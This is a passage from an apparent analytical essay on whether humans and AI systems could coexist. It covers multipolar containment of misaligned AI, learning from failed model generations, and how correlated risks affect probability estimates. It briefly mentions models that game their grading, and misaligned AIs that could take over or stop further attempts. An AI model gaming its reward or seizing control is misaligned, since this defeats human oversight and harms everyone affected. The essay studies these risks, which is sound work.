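The aligned majority could make its position safer by finding a low-overhead alignment method that works for stronger systems, demonstrating the danger well enough to persuade governments to monitor AI, or fixing enough security flaws to contain even very capable systems. Any of these would make misaligned AI rarer, and the majority could use its growing advantage to keep it rare.

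One of the conditions Karnofsky considered favourable has weakened. When he wrote, developers trained models mainly on text and used little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. He expected this to change, and Christiano's concern about models that game their grading suggests that it has. Karnofsky's hope that AIs will help with alignment is still central to current plans. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

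*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* adds that a world with many AIs lets people learn from their mistakes. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without ever seeing a similar system, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. Suppose the first generation of powerful systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and the chance rises by ten points with each of the next four. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one generation is aligned is about 85 percent, compared with 10 percent under a singleton, which would give people only the first attempt.

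Learning from mistakes works only if the failed generations don't take over or stop people from trying again. The essay compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a society can contain as long as most of its members cooperate and attack is not much easier than defence. Early misaligned systems are most likely to be containable if they are also weak, so learning from mistakes is more likely to work when progress is slow, as well as when there are many systems.

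### Why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied

One way to estimate the chance of coexistence is to multiply the probabilities of everything it requires. Suppose it requires slow growth, a low alignment tax and defence that takes few resources, and each has a 30 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 2.7 percent.

That is right only if the three requirements are independent, and they may have a common cause. For example, if intelligence brings smaller gains than people expect, AI may improve slowly, researchers may have more time to reduce the tax, and new weapons may arrive too gradually to overwhelm defenders. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the gains are this small. If they are, each requirement has an 80 percent chance of being met, and if they aren't, each has about a 9 percent chance. Each requirement still has a 30 percent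 chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is 15 percent.

The same problem affects Karnofsky's three main objections to his own optimism: AI may improve too quickly, capable systems may naturally develop ambitious goals of their own, and attack may be much easier than defence. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely to be correct. If each has a 40 percent chance of being correct and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only 22 percent. If they are all right or all wrong together, that chance is 60 percent.

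Yearly risks are also linked because nobody knows how large they are. Suppose the risk of breakdown is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent a year. At the average risk of 0.55 percent, a balance would have a 0.4 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The correct figure is 18 percent, because the balance has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long at the lower risk and almost no chance at the higher one.

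Coexistence could also come about in several ways. Strong defences might protect both sides, each might deter the other, they might make agreements that neither can profitably break, or they might settle so far apart that war is pointless. If each of these four routes has a 10 percent chance of working and they are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one works. But a single reckless system with a runaway lead could close all four. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 percent. Such links raise the chance that a list of requirements will all be met, but lower the chance that at least one of several alternatives will work.
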